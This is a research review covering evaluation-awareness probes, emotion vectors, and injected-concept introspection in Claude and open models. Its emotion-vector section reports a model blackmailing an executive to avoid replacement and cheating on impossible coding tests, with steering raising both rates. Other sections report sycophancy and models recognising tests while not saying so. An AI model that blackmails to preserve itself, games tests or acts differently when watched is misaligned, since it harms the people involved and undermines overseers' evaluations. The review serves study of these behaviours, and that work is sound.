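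This objection means that a standard probe's success is poor evidence that models recognise tests, but it leaves open whether they do. It applies less directly to the power law, because Chaudhary and colleagues trained their probes on yes-no questions that look the same on both sides of the contrast. Their SAD test prompts could still differ in format, and Devbunova studied only one model.

The second probe may have succeeded by learning to recognise where the deployment prompts came from. Both sets of them came from the same collection of user requests, while the evaluation prompts came from elsewhere. Neither probe classified any prompts from two benchmarks of harmful requests as evaluation, even though those prompts are tests.

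Nayan and colleagues also ran their yes-no probes on Devbunova's prompts, and the results for Gemma 3 bear directly on the trend.

| Gemma 3 chat model | AUROC on SAD | AUROC with format controlled |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.680 | 0.745 |
| 4B | 0.755 | 0.673 |
| 12B | 0.810 | 0.728 |

The steady rise on SAD, which closely fitted a power law, disappears when the answer can no longer be inferred from the format. Three models are too few to show that format caused the rise, but the original law needed this kind of check.

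A low AUROC doesn't show that a model fails to represent the distinction, either. In Gemma 2 9B, a probe that Nayan and colleagues trained on SAD prompts reached an AUROC of 0.996 on other SAD prompts, compared with 0.707 for the best yes-no probe. The scaling studies measure how well a direction transfers from artificial questions to SAD, not how much information the activations contain. The probe trained on SAD might itself rely on prompt format, though.

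*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026), a later paper co-written by the power-law paper's lead author, presents evidence that small and large models use different cues. Singh and Chaudhary asked six models to classify prompts and explain their reasoning. In models with fewer than five billion parameters, formatting and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons. In models with 12 to 14 billion, this fell to about 60%, and about 35% of the reasons involved remembering a benchmark or working out the purpose of the prompt. Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge that the stated reasons may not be the ones that determined the answers. If the stated reasons are roughly accurate, the same score measures different things in small and large models.

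### Instruction tuning and the question of one capability

Nayan and colleagues tested 37 open models, mostly with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For their main comparison, they gave the models 500 chat transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation, rather than using probes. Twenty-four models did better than chance, and the best, Qwen 3 14B, had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people.

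Within a model family, instruction tuning raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17. A tenfold increase in size raised it by only about 0.07 on average. At that rate, matching the largest gain from tuning would take more than a 200-fold increase in size. Nayan and colleagues conclude that training matters more than scale.

This doesn't directly refute the power law, because Chaudhary and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models and measured activations instead of answers. The conclusion doesn't extend to probes. Tuning raised the best probe's AUROC on SAD in four of the 11 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen 2 families, and lowered it in the other seven. Tuning may mainly help a model answer the question it is asked.

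The more serious challenge is to the concept of evaluation awareness. Nayan and colleagues compared six plausible measures of it, including probe scores, answers about transcripts and changes in behaviour when a prompt mentions a test. Only one of the 15 pairs had a significant correlation. Models that were better at spotting tests changed their responses to harmful requests less when the framing changed (correlation −0.79). The correlation between spotting tests and probe scores was −0.11, indistinguishable from zero.

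A scaling law for one of these measures is therefore little help in predicting the others. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a study of six open models, also concludes that no single metric captures evaluation awareness. Weak correlations can also come from noisy measurements, and the disagreements over Gemma 2 suggest the probe scores are noisy. But unless someone finds a more reliable measure that predicts behaviour, a forecast of "evaluation awareness" in a larger model has no clear meaning.

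### Unspoken suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used a different method to study a frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6: natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text descriptions. *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that these descriptions showed signs of evaluation awareness in 16% of tests for destructive actions during coding, although Claude never mentioned this in its output. The figure was 26% for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and less than 1% for real conversations from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on them.

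These descriptions can be more specific than a probe score. In a test that gave Claude an opportunity for blackmail, one description was of a scenario constructed to manipulate Claude. But the descriptions can be false, so Anthropic tries to confirm them in other ways. The comparison with real conversations also doesn't control for format, since a benchmark coding problem differs from an ordinary chat in many ways.

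The percentages can't be placed on the power-law curve because they measure how often a suspicion appears in the descriptions, while the curve shows how well a probe separates two sets of prompts.

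## Emotion vectors: from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to small open models

Before April 2026, researchers had already found directions for emotions in open models and had used such directions to steer what models write. That month, Anthropic published the most detailed study of the subject, which described directions for emotion concepts, such as calm and desperation, in the activations of a frontier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Other groups soon tried to reproduce its results in smaller open models. This research concerns how models represent emotions and what those representations do, and Anthropic does not claim that Claude feels anything.

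### 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, started from a list of 171 emotion words. Claude wrote 1,200 short stories for each word, in which a character experiences that emotion. The team then ran the stories back through the model and averaged each story's activations from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be clear. The vector for an emotion e is a difference in means:

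v_e = mean(h | stories about e) − mean(h | all stories)

They also recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues, found the directions in which those activations varied most, and removed these directions from every vector. Most of the results come from one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. Raising only the dose in the message, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, makes the "terrified" vector more active in the later layers.

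Sofroniew and colleagues used principal component analysis to see how the emotion vectors are arranged. This method finds the direction along which the vectors differ most, then the next most important direction, and so on. In Claude, the first component matches valence, or how pleasant an emotion is, and the second matches arousal, or how intense it is. Their correlations with people's ratings of 45 emotions in an older psychological study were 0.81 and 0.66. The researchers don't find this layout surprising, since even simple word embeddings might show something similar, but they treat it as a check that the vectors make sense.

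The main finding is that steering with the vectors changes what Claude does. When Claude chose between pairs of activities, adding the "blissful" vector to an activity's description made Claude prefer that activity more, and adding the "hostile" vector made Claude prefer it less. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering with a vector had a correlation of 0.85 with how strongly the vector's activity without steering tracked Claude's preferences.

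Steering with the vectors also changed how often the model misbehaved. In one scenario, Claude works as an email assistant and learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at 5% of the usual activation length raised this to 72%, and adding "calm" at the same strength lowered it to zero. The team had to use an early version of the model because the released one recognises the scenario as a test so often that it doesn't blackmail anyone.

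Steering had similar effects in programming tasks with tests that no honest solution can pass. Claude can admit this or cheat, for instance by writing code that works only on the test cases. Increasing the strength of the "desperate" vector from −0.1 to +0.1 raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%. In one example, the steered model cheated without any sign of desperation in its writing. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made Claude more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with users who were wrong, while subtracting these vectors made it harsher.

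Valence alone doesn't predict these effects. Steering with either the "happy" or the "sad" vector reduced blackmail, although the two are near opposite ends of the valence axis. Finding that axis in another model is therefore weak evidence that steering would affect its behavior in the same way.

### The valence axis in Gemma 4 E4B and Apertus-8B

van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, repeated the extraction on two instruction-tuned models, Gemma 4 E4B and Apertus-8B, whose developers have also released its training data. Each model wrote nine stories for each of the 171 emotions, and the team ran both collections through both models. The first component's correlation with human valence ratings reached 0.83 in Gemma and 0.76 in Apertus, close to Claude's 0.81.

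These numbers are less comparable than they look. The ratings used for the open models come from a different, larger source than the 45 used for Claude. The open models' scores are also the best from 40 and 31 layers, while Claude's comes from a single layer. The choice of layer matters a great deal, as the correlations for Gemma's stories show.

| Relative depth | Apertus-8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|
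| 38% | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| About 66% | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| About 96% | 0.76 | 0.18 |

In Gemma, the correlation peaks at layer 16 of 42 and collapses one layer later. In Apertus, it is near zero through the first half of the model, rises sharply around layer 21 of 32 and stays high after that. The Gemma replication would have appeared to fail if it had measured only at the relative depth used for Claude.

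A low correlation means that valence is no longer the largest difference between the vectors, but the layer may still carry information about it. In Gemma, the overall arrangement of the emotions changed little across the layers where the correlation collapsed, so van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the information is still there. In Apertus, the correlation hardly changes between layers 2 and 12, which suggests that some other difference between the stories, possibly their length, dominates the vectors there.

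Arousal replicated less well. The correlation for arousal never exceeded 0.21 in either model with stories written by Apertus, but it reached 0.45 in Apertus and 0.43 in Gemma with stories written by Gemma. Both are well below Claude's 0.66. Gemma's stories gave better results in both models, so the difference probably comes from the writing.

A replication on a larger model follows Anthropic's procedure more closely. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* used 205,200 new stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a layer two-thirds of the way through the base version of Gemma 2 27B. The correlations were 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal. Because only 45 emotions had ratings, the uncertainty range for valence is wide (0.54 to 0.85), and the gap from Claude's correlation could be due to chance.

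The same study tested the token embeddings, before any layer had processed the text, and found a correlation of 0.48 for valence but only 0.18 for arousal. Much of the valence axis therefore comes from the words themselves, which makes it one of the easier things to find in a small model.

### A comparison that found no valence order

Jeong (2026) reached a more negative conclusion in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, which compared two ways of extracting vectors for 20 emotions. In the first, the model writes ten stories per emotion, and the experimenter takes the activation halfway through each. In the second, which also works for base models, the model reads three prepared passages per emotion, and the experimenter takes the activation at the last token.

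In all seven models where Jeong could compare the two methods, emotion vectors extracted while the model wrote text were better separated than those extracted while it read text. The average similarity between vectors was 0.36 to 0.63 with writing and 0.60 to 0.67 with reading, where lower is better. But neither method gave opposite emotions opposite vectors. "Happy" and "sad" had a cosine similarity of 0.32 in the best case, and "loving" and "hostile" had 0.18. Jeong concludes that Anthropic's method doesn't order emotions by valence in small models, perhaps because the models lack the capacity.

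The designs differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apertus-8B and Gemma 4 E4B | Jeong's writing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 171 | 171 | 20 |
| Stories per emotion | 1,200 | 9 | 10 |
| Tokens used | all from the 50th on | all | one per story |
| Removed from the vectors | average over all emotions, main directions in neutral text | main directions in neutral text | average of neutral stories |
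| Layer | two-thirds of the way through | nearly all | middle |
| Test of valence | match with human ratings | match with human ratings | similarity of opposite emotions |

Model size is an unlikely explanation, because Jeong's extraction tests included Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which are about as large as Apertus. The source of the stories isn't a good explanation either, because nine stories per emotion, generated by a small model, were enough to find valence in Apertus and Gemma.

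The baseline probably matters more. Anthropic subtracts the average over all emotions, while Jeong subtracts the average of neutral stories, so each of Jeong's vectors still contains whatever emotional stories have in common. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, one for how emotional the text is and one for its valence. Neutral stories average (0, 0), happy stories (4, 1) and sad stories (4, −1). Subtracting the neutral average leaves (4, 1) and (4, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 15 ÷ 17 = 0.88. Subtracting the average of the two emotions, (4, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine similarity of −1.

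The same model can therefore pass or fail Jeong's test depending on the baseline. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the overall average first, so a shared component doesn't prevent it from detecting valence. Jeong acknowledges that these models may have a weak valence structure that appears only as differences among positive similarities, because their activations tend to point in similar directions whatever the text. In Gemma 3 1B, even unrelated factual sentences had a similarity of 0.99.

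The choice of layer could add to the problem. Jeong picked the middle layer after testing four layers of one model, SmolLM2-1.7B. Valence wasn't the first component at the middle layer of Apertus or Gemma 4 E4B either. This explanation is untested, because nobody has run both procedures on the same model and scored them against the same human ratings. Still, the negative result is more informative about the extraction method and the test than about what small models can represent.

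### Steering emotions in models of 124 million to 3 billion parameters

Vectors without a clear valence order can still steer a model. Jeong steered nine models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Llama 3.2 3B, toward emotions such as calm, hostility and desperation. Jeong added the vectors to every layer at once, scaled to between 0.5% and 5% of the usual activation length.

Jeong reports that adding each vector increased its own activity in every model, but that increase is almost automatic. Better evidence comes from a separate emotion classifier applied to the generated text, which showed the emotion shifting in the intended direction in 37 of 40 comparisons. When Jeong steered GPT-2 from aggression toward calm, the classifier's probability of anger fell from 0.95 to 0.04 as the steering strength rose from 1% to 2%. The paper reports no random-direction controls for these tests,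 so part of the effect might come from disturbing the model in any direction, though a random vector would be unlikely to produce the intended emotion so often.

At a strength of 5%, Gemma 2 2B still wrote coherent text, while Gemma 3 1B repeated single words and Llama 3.2 3B became incoherent. Qwen 2.5 1.5B slipped into Chinese words that fitted the emotion, such as one meaning "invade" when steered toward hostility. Jeong recommends the chat version of Gemma 2 2B as the best balance between a strong effect and good writing. The differences were related more to model family than to size, and a strength that leaves one small model's text coherent may ruin another's.

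### How similar is the geometry across small models?

Jeong's second paper, *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026), compares twelve models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, made up of base and chat versions from six families. Jeong gave every model the same passages for 21 emotions, including "neutral". This time Jeong subtracted the average over all the emotions, as Anthropic does, and chose the layer that best separated the emotions.

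Vectors from different models have different numbers of dimensions, so the paper compares the relationships between emotions instead. It measures the similarity of each of the 210 pairs formed by 21 emotions, which gives a list of 210 similarities for each model. Two models' lists are correlated if the models tend to agree on which emotions are similar, for example by both placing "afraid" near "anxious" and far from "grateful". Among the chat models of five families (Qwen 2.5, SmolLM2, Llama 3.2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral), the rank correlations were fairly high, ranging from 0.74 (between the 1.5B Qwen model and the 8B Llama model) to 0.92.

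Gemma 3 1B was the exception. Its chat version had correlations of 0.53 to 0.63 with the five families, while its base version had correlations of about 0.2 with all of them and with its own chat version. Jeong treats the base model's low scores as unreliable because almost all of its activations point the same way, so small numerical errors can obscure the differences between emotions. Some of its later layers also produced invalid numbers at 16-bit precision. Researchers who want a small Gemma model for this kind of work have reason to choose a different one.

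The high correlations probably overstate how much the models share. All of them processed the same few passages, so an accidental resemblance between two passages would show up in every model. The extraction method also matters more than the choice of model. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, changing details such as the token position, the layer and the number of stories reduced the agreement between two sets of vectors from the same model to 0.02 or 0.03. Changing only the numerical precision from 16 to 8 bits lowered it to 0.22 in Mistral and 0.53 in Llama. Two published studies of emotion vectors may therefore disagree only because their extraction methods differ.

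Models with similar emotion geometries can also behave differently. The geometries of Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B had a correlation of 0.81, but when a user repeatedly insisted on a wrong answer, Qwen gave up a correct one in 80% of scenarios and Llama in 20%. There were only ten scenarios, and giving in to pressure may have little to do with emotion.

### Acting on a hidden valence

*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) tested whether pleasant or unpleasant steering affects a model's later choice when nothing in the text reveals the steering. The study used seven open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. For each model, Berg and Kaiser computed a single valence vector by taking the difference between mean activations on pleasant and unpleasant passages and removing the main directions of neutral text.

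The model "visits" two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each, and writes a few sentences about every visit. It then chooses where to continue. Steering the model while it writes about one zone would make the text itself more cheerful or gloomy, and that alone could explain the choice. Berg and Kaiser therefore had the model write all the passages without steering. They then ran the finished text through the model again, steering only at the tokens about one zone, and switched steering off before the choice.

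Only the model's cache can carry the effect in this design. The cache holds the numbers that attention computed for earlier tokens and reads again when processing later ones. The measure is how far steering shifts the model's preference for the steered zone:

margin = log p(steered zone) − log p(other zone)

In OLMo 2 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the margin rose steadily as steering went from unpleasant to pleasant. Steering along random directions of the same length had much smaller effects. The table shows which models had a clear effect on this question, and the results when Berg and Kaiser combined it with a second question about which zone the model would avoid.

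| Model | Where to continue | Combined with the "avoid" question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | yes | yes |
| Qwen 3 14B | yes | yes |
| Mistral Small 24B | yes | yes |
| Gemma 3 27B | no | yes, but weaker at the highest strengths |
| OLMo 2 32B | yes | yes |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | yes | yes |
| Qwen 3 32B | no | yes, entirely from the "avoid" question |

Size doesn't explain the pattern, since the smallest model shows the effect and, on the main question, Qwen 3 shows it at 14B but not at 32B. But the study tested no model near two billion parameters, and its one Gemma model gave a mixed result, so it gives little basis for predicting Gemma 2 2B's behavior.

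Berg and Kaiser also tested three models on rewritten passages in which a person called Maya visited the zones. Steering the model during her visits shifted its own choice about as much as steering it during its own visits had. It also shifted the model's prediction for someone who had never been to either zone. The valence seems to become attached to the place, so the effect on the model's choice isn't evidence that it remembers how it felt.

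In OLMo 2 32B, the valence vector pointed in nearly the same direction at every training stage, including in the base model, where it had almost no influence on choice. Most of the influence appeared during preference optimisation, when developers train a model on pairs of better and worse answers. A clear valence axis in a small base model might therefore have no effect on its choices, even if it might in the chat version.

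In a final test, OLMo could use a tool to clear an unexplained "adjustment" to its processing. It did so on 35% of turns under strong unpleasant steering, compared with 4% to 5% under pleasant steering and about 7% under random directions. It rarely used another tool to give itself pleasant steering. OLMo could see the gloomy text it had written, so it may have reacted to that instead of to a hidden state. Berg and Kaiser say their results don't settle whether any experience accompanies these states.

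### Which of Claude's effects small models have shown

Researchers have now found the valence axis in several open models, but they have not run comparable tests of most of the behavioural effects that made the Claude study important.

| Effect of emotion steering in Claude | Evidence from smaller open models |
|---|---|
| Emotional tone of the text | Found in nine models, 124M to 3B |
| Preferences between activities | Related effect on the choice of zone in models of 8B to 32B |
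| Sycophancy | Reported for Llama and Qwen models |
| Cheating on impossible programming tasks | Not tested in these studies |
| Blackmail | Not tested in these studies |

The entry on sycophancy rests on work by Sun and colleagues. According to van der Ben and colleagues, that work controlled both refusal and sycophancy by steering along valence and arousal. Neither the replication on Apertus and Gemma 4 nor the one on Gemma 2 27B included steering, so they support the geometry of the emotion vectors but don't test its effects on behavior.

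Blackmail would be hard to study in a model with two billion parameters. The model has to infer both a threat and an opportunity from a series of emails, and a low blackmail rate might only mean that it failed to connect them. The programming test is more promising, because a newer small model such as Gemma 4 E2B can write short programs. An experimenter could check that the model solves versions of the tasks that can be solved honestly, then steer it toward desperation or calm on the impossible versions, using random directions as a control.

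## Noticing an injected concept: from Claude Opus to small open models

Steering can change a model's behaviour without leaving any sign in its writing, as it once did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model that noticed the change in its own activations might be able to warn its users. It might also notice when researchers steer it during a safety test. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested nine Claude models for the ability to notice such changes, which it calls introspective awareness. The paper leaves open whether the models have any subjective experience.

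### Injecting a thought into Claude

The main experiment has four steps:

1. Send the model "Tell me about bread" and record the activation just before its reply. Do the same for many other words and subtract their average. The result is a concept vector for bread.
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations. Ask whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about.
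3. Add the concept vector at one layer, starting just before the question and continuing through the reply.
4. Have a second model judge the reply. A success must be coherent, say yes, name the right concept, and report the thought before mentioning the word.

The last condition is needed because steering a model toward bread makes it write about bread whether or not it detects the injection. If it writes "bread" and then remarks that the word was odd, it may have noticed only by reading its own output.

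At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. It made no false reports in 100 trials with nothing injected. The best layer was about two-thirds of the way through the model, but Lindsey compared layers at a fixed multiplier, which may have affected where the peak appeared. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) reports that concept vectors in Gemma 3 27B grow about twentyfold in length between layers 21 and 41, so the same multiplier adds a much larger vector in later layers.

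Claude failed in several ways. With the vector for "ocean", it denied detecting anything, then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." At high strengths it lost track of the question, and with "dust" it reported a speck of dust. Claude detected random vectors less readily than concept vectors. They had to be as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the usual setting, and even then it noticed only 9 out of 100.

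Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, but among the other Claude models success had little to do with general capability. None of the base models could tell whether a concept had been injected.

### How a shift toward "yes" imitates detection

A model answers yes or no according to which has the higher score. If those are the only two answers, the probability of "yes" depends on the gap between the scores:

gap = score(yes) − score(no)

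p(yes) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap))

Suppose that steering disturbs a model in a way that adds 4 to this gap, whatever the question.

| Question | Gap before | Gap after | p(yes) before | p(yes) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you detect an injected thought? | −3 | 1 | 5% | 73% |
| Is the Earth flat? | −8 | −4 | 0.03% | 2% |

The shift is the same in both rows, but someone who only counted answers would conclude that the model detects injections and that steering doesn't make it say yes to everything. The model could even name the concept without detecting the injection, because the vector is still pushing it toward "bread" when it says what the thought is about.

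Godet (2025), in *Introspection or confusion?*, found this pattern in a 22-billion-parameter Mistral model. At a moderate injection strength, the model answered yes when asked about an injected thought and no when asked whether 1+1=3, yet the gap rose similarly for both questions. Godet saw the same effect in Qwen and Llama models with as few as half a billion parameters.

### The control in Llama and in 14 open models

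In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2026), Hahami, Sinha and colleagues ran the fullest test of one small model. They injected concepts into Llama 3.1 8B at eight layers and five strengths, and asked it either about the injection or about a plain fact, such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. Across the 40 settings, the shifts for the two kinds of question correlated at 0.999. At the strongest setting, the gap rose by 3.19 for the detection question and by 3.22 for the factual ones.

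Without this control, the same setting would have given a detection accuracy of 97.3%. That figure counts any movement toward "yes" as a detection, even if the answer stays the same. The gap started at −3.96 and rose by an average of 3.19 to −0.77, so on average the model still leaned toward "no".

A broader replication covered 14 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. It subtracted the shift on factual questions from the shift on the detection question. The average difference was 0.013, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.16, so there was no sign of detection overall. But individual models varied widely:

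| Model | Detection shift minus factual shift |
|---|---|
| Qwen 1.7B | 4.14 |
| Llama 3B | 3.27 |
| OLMo 7B | −2.79 |
| Qwen 32B | −2.83 |

The positive scores in the table come from small models, although an ability that grows with size should be stronger in larger ones. These scores may not reflect detection at all. In these models, injection tended to pull the gap toward zero from either side, so questions with a confident answer moved furthest. If injection halved every gap, a question at −8 would move by 4 and one at −3 by only 1.5. The shifts would differ because the model started out more confident on the first question, whether or not it noticed anything.

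The replication also included questions about particular concepts. None of the 14 models leaned significantly more toward "yes" when asked about the injected concept than when asked about an unrelated one.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, likewise found no detection in eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. The models' reports separated real interventions from sham ones with an AUROC of 0.5007. Ferrara trained linear probes on the activations of two of the models, and these recovered the same information with 75% and 95.8% accuracy. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer on every usable trial, but its stated confidence was lower when Ferrara had altered its activations (AUROC 0.647).

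### Asking where the change is

In the localisation test, Hahami and colleagues listed ten short sentences, injected a concept at the tokens of one, and asked the model for that sentence's number. A general shift toward "yes" can't help with this task. The researchers moved the injection through all ten positions, so always answering "3" would score only 10%. Llama 3.1 8B reached 88% with injections at layer 2.

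In the strength comparison, the researchers injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked the model which injection was stronger. They then swapped the strengths to cancel any preference for the first or second sentence. Accuracy was 83%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Both abilities disappeared when the injection came in the later layers, whereas Claude did best with injections two-thirds of the way through its layers. Hahami and colleagues explain that the peak comes early because attention must carry the disturbance from the altered sentence to the end of the prompt, and further layers must then turn it into an answer. An injection at layer 20 leaves too few layers to do both. In the layer just after the injection, all 32 attention heads attended more to the altered sentence than before.

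The disturbances were also large. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) estimate in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* that the best localisation result used a vector about twice as long as a typical activation at that layer. The steering vector that raised Claude's blackmail rate was only 5% of the length of a typical activation. A small model that can locate the larger disturbance may well miss the smaller one.

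Another weakness of localisation is that it reveals to the model that an injection took place. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) fixed this by adding "none" as an answer option alongside the ten positions. The study injected concepts at single tokens in three chat models and averaged the results over six ways of labelling the positions.

| Model | Correct position after an injection | Correct "none" without one |
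|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

This is better evidence of detection in small models than any yes-or-no result. Random vectors of the same length scored below chance, so a large disturbance alone isn't enough to produce these scores. The scores are somewhat inflated, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in a preliminary round. They also depend on the labels. With shuffled digits, Llama correctly answered "none" on only 13% of trials.

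### Six models from 1 to 26 billion parameters

In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (July 2026), Hahami, Sinha and Jain tested three Llama and three Gemma 4 models on localisation and strength comparison, using 1,000 concept vectors for each. The table gives approximate accuracies at each model's best layer and strength. The Gemma figures are for abstract concepts.

| Model | Test | Best accuracy | Chance |
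|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | localisation | at or below chance | 20% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | localisation | 65% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | localisation | 88% | 20% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | strength comparison | 85% | 50% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | strength comparison | 90% | 50% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | strength comparison | 95% | 50% |

All the models except Llama 1B beat chance on both tests. Accuracy generally rose with size, though not at every step.

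These are peak results, and the ability mostly disappears away from the best settings. In a version with ten sentences, where guessing gives 10%, average accuracy over all the layers and strengths tried was 9.6% for the 1B model, 14.4% for the 3B and 16.8% for the 8B. These averages are hard to compare across models because the strengths were raw multipliers.

Hahami and colleagues fine-tuned the 1B model to name the altered sentence, which raised its average localisation score from 9.6% to 60.6%. They argue that the skill carries over to strength comparison, where the best kind of training raised the average from 30.2% to 52.2%. But guessing gives 50% on that test, so the average mostly shows a rise from below chance to about chance. The peak score is stronger evidence that the skill carries over, since it rose from 49.9% to 100%.

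### How little localisation takes

Locating a change may require much less than the word "introspection" suggests. Rubin and colleagues tested the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 throughout its training by adding a vector four times the usual activation length to one of nine sentences. Very early in training, after 8.4 billion tokens, a linear probe at the end of the prompt could identify the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were still at chance (11.1%). In the finished base model, the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%.

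The trace appears even without training. In networks with random parameters, a probe found the altered sentence 31.5% of the time after a very strong injection, compared with 11.5% with no injection. Attention mixes information between tokens whatever the parameters are, so a large disturbance affects later tokens, and the model only has to learn to detect that effect.

The OLMo base model located injections well, but Lindsey's base models couldn't tell whether there had been one. Success at locating injections is therefore weak evidence that a model would pass the detection test used on Claude. Scores also depend heavily on the layer, with the finished OLMo model scoring 89.6% for injections at layer 0 and 37.7% at layer 6.

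### A hidden signal in Qwen 32B

Most of these experiments look at the model's answer. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) instead measured the probability of "yes" in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They also changed Lindsey's design by steering only while the model processed the first turn of a conversation, whose text was fixed in advance. They turned steering off before asking the question, so any later effect had to come through the cache of earlier tokens, as in Berg and Kaiser's experiment with hidden valence.

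With the standard prompt, an injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to only 0.3%. The team then added a document that explained how a model could gain access to its earlier states and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document, an injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues compared this with several kinds of control question. On questions with an obvious answer, the probability of "yes" changed by less than 0.2 percentage points, but this is weak evidence on its own, for the reason in the toy example. The detection question went from 0.8% to 39.9%, which means that the gap rose by about 4.4, and the same rise would take a question from 0.001% to just 0.08%. If the gap rose by 4.4 on every question, though, a 50% question would go to 99%, and questions near 50%, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, changed by at most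 8 points. The results therefore don't fit a simple push toward "yes". Some doubt remains, because questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, changed by up to 26 points and in several conditions changed more than the detection question.

The model could also pick the injected concept from a list of nine much more often than chance. It was right almost every time for "programming" and never for "cats" or "bread". When the team converted intermediate activations into token probabilities, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% around layer 60 of 64. It then fell sharply in the last few layers, so most of this signal didn't show up in the final answers.

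The effect of the prompt is hard to predict. Meaningless filler text followed by a vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" gave a balanced accuracy of 84%, higher than the accurate explanation did. In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory document lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%. A negative result from one prompt on one model is therefore weak evidence of what the model can do.

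### A circuit in Gemma 3 27B

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), co-authored by Lindsey, traced how Gemma 3 27B detects injected concepts. The researchers injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62, about 60% of the way through. The model reported an injected thought in about 39% of trials with an injection and in none without one.

The researchers used the Gemma Scope 2 tools to break the later computation into features. By default, a set of "gate" features in the later layers pushes the model to answer "no". An injected concept activates many weaker features soon after the injection, which together switch the gates off. When the researchers reset the gates to their values from a run without injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Resetting the features that most directly promote "yes" made no meaningful difference.

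Macar and colleagues give the most detailed reply to the yes-bias objection. They took pairs of easily detected concepts and tested the difference between the two vectors in each pair. In 23% of pairs, the model reported an injection for both the difference and its opposite, which could not happen if the vectors worked only because they pointed toward a "yes" direction.

That rules out a single "yes" direction as the explanation, but not a general loss of confidence, which a disturbance in either direction could cause. Many of the gate features are active around negative answers to all kinds of questions. If they also produce the "no" to unrelated questions, switching them off is a more complicated kind of yes-bias.

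The ability to notice an injected concept seems to depend on how a chat model is trained. The base version of Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, false reports fell to nearly zero only after preference optimisation, the same stage at which hidden valence gained most of its influence in an earlier OLMo model. Training can also hide the ability. Suppressing Gemma's refusal direction raised detection from 11% to 64% at a lower steering strength, and raised false reports from 0% to 7%. Some of Gemma's denials may therefore come from a learned tendency to deny having inner states.

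### Noticing that something is odd

Even a model that detects an injection may fail to identify the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen 3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layers, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of coherent replies and Llama in 32%, with no false reports in 30 control runs for Qwen and 50 for Llama. But neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it was "apple" 75% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect an anomaly and then make up its content.

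Models can report an injected concept when the anomaly is in the prompt rather than the activations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials in which the prompt pushed the model toward a concept, with no injection. Four open models often called these injections too, even when instructed to tell the two apart. Localisation has the same problem. In informal tests without any steering, Qwen 2.5 14B and Gemma 3 27B always chose a sentence full of typos as the one with the injected thought.

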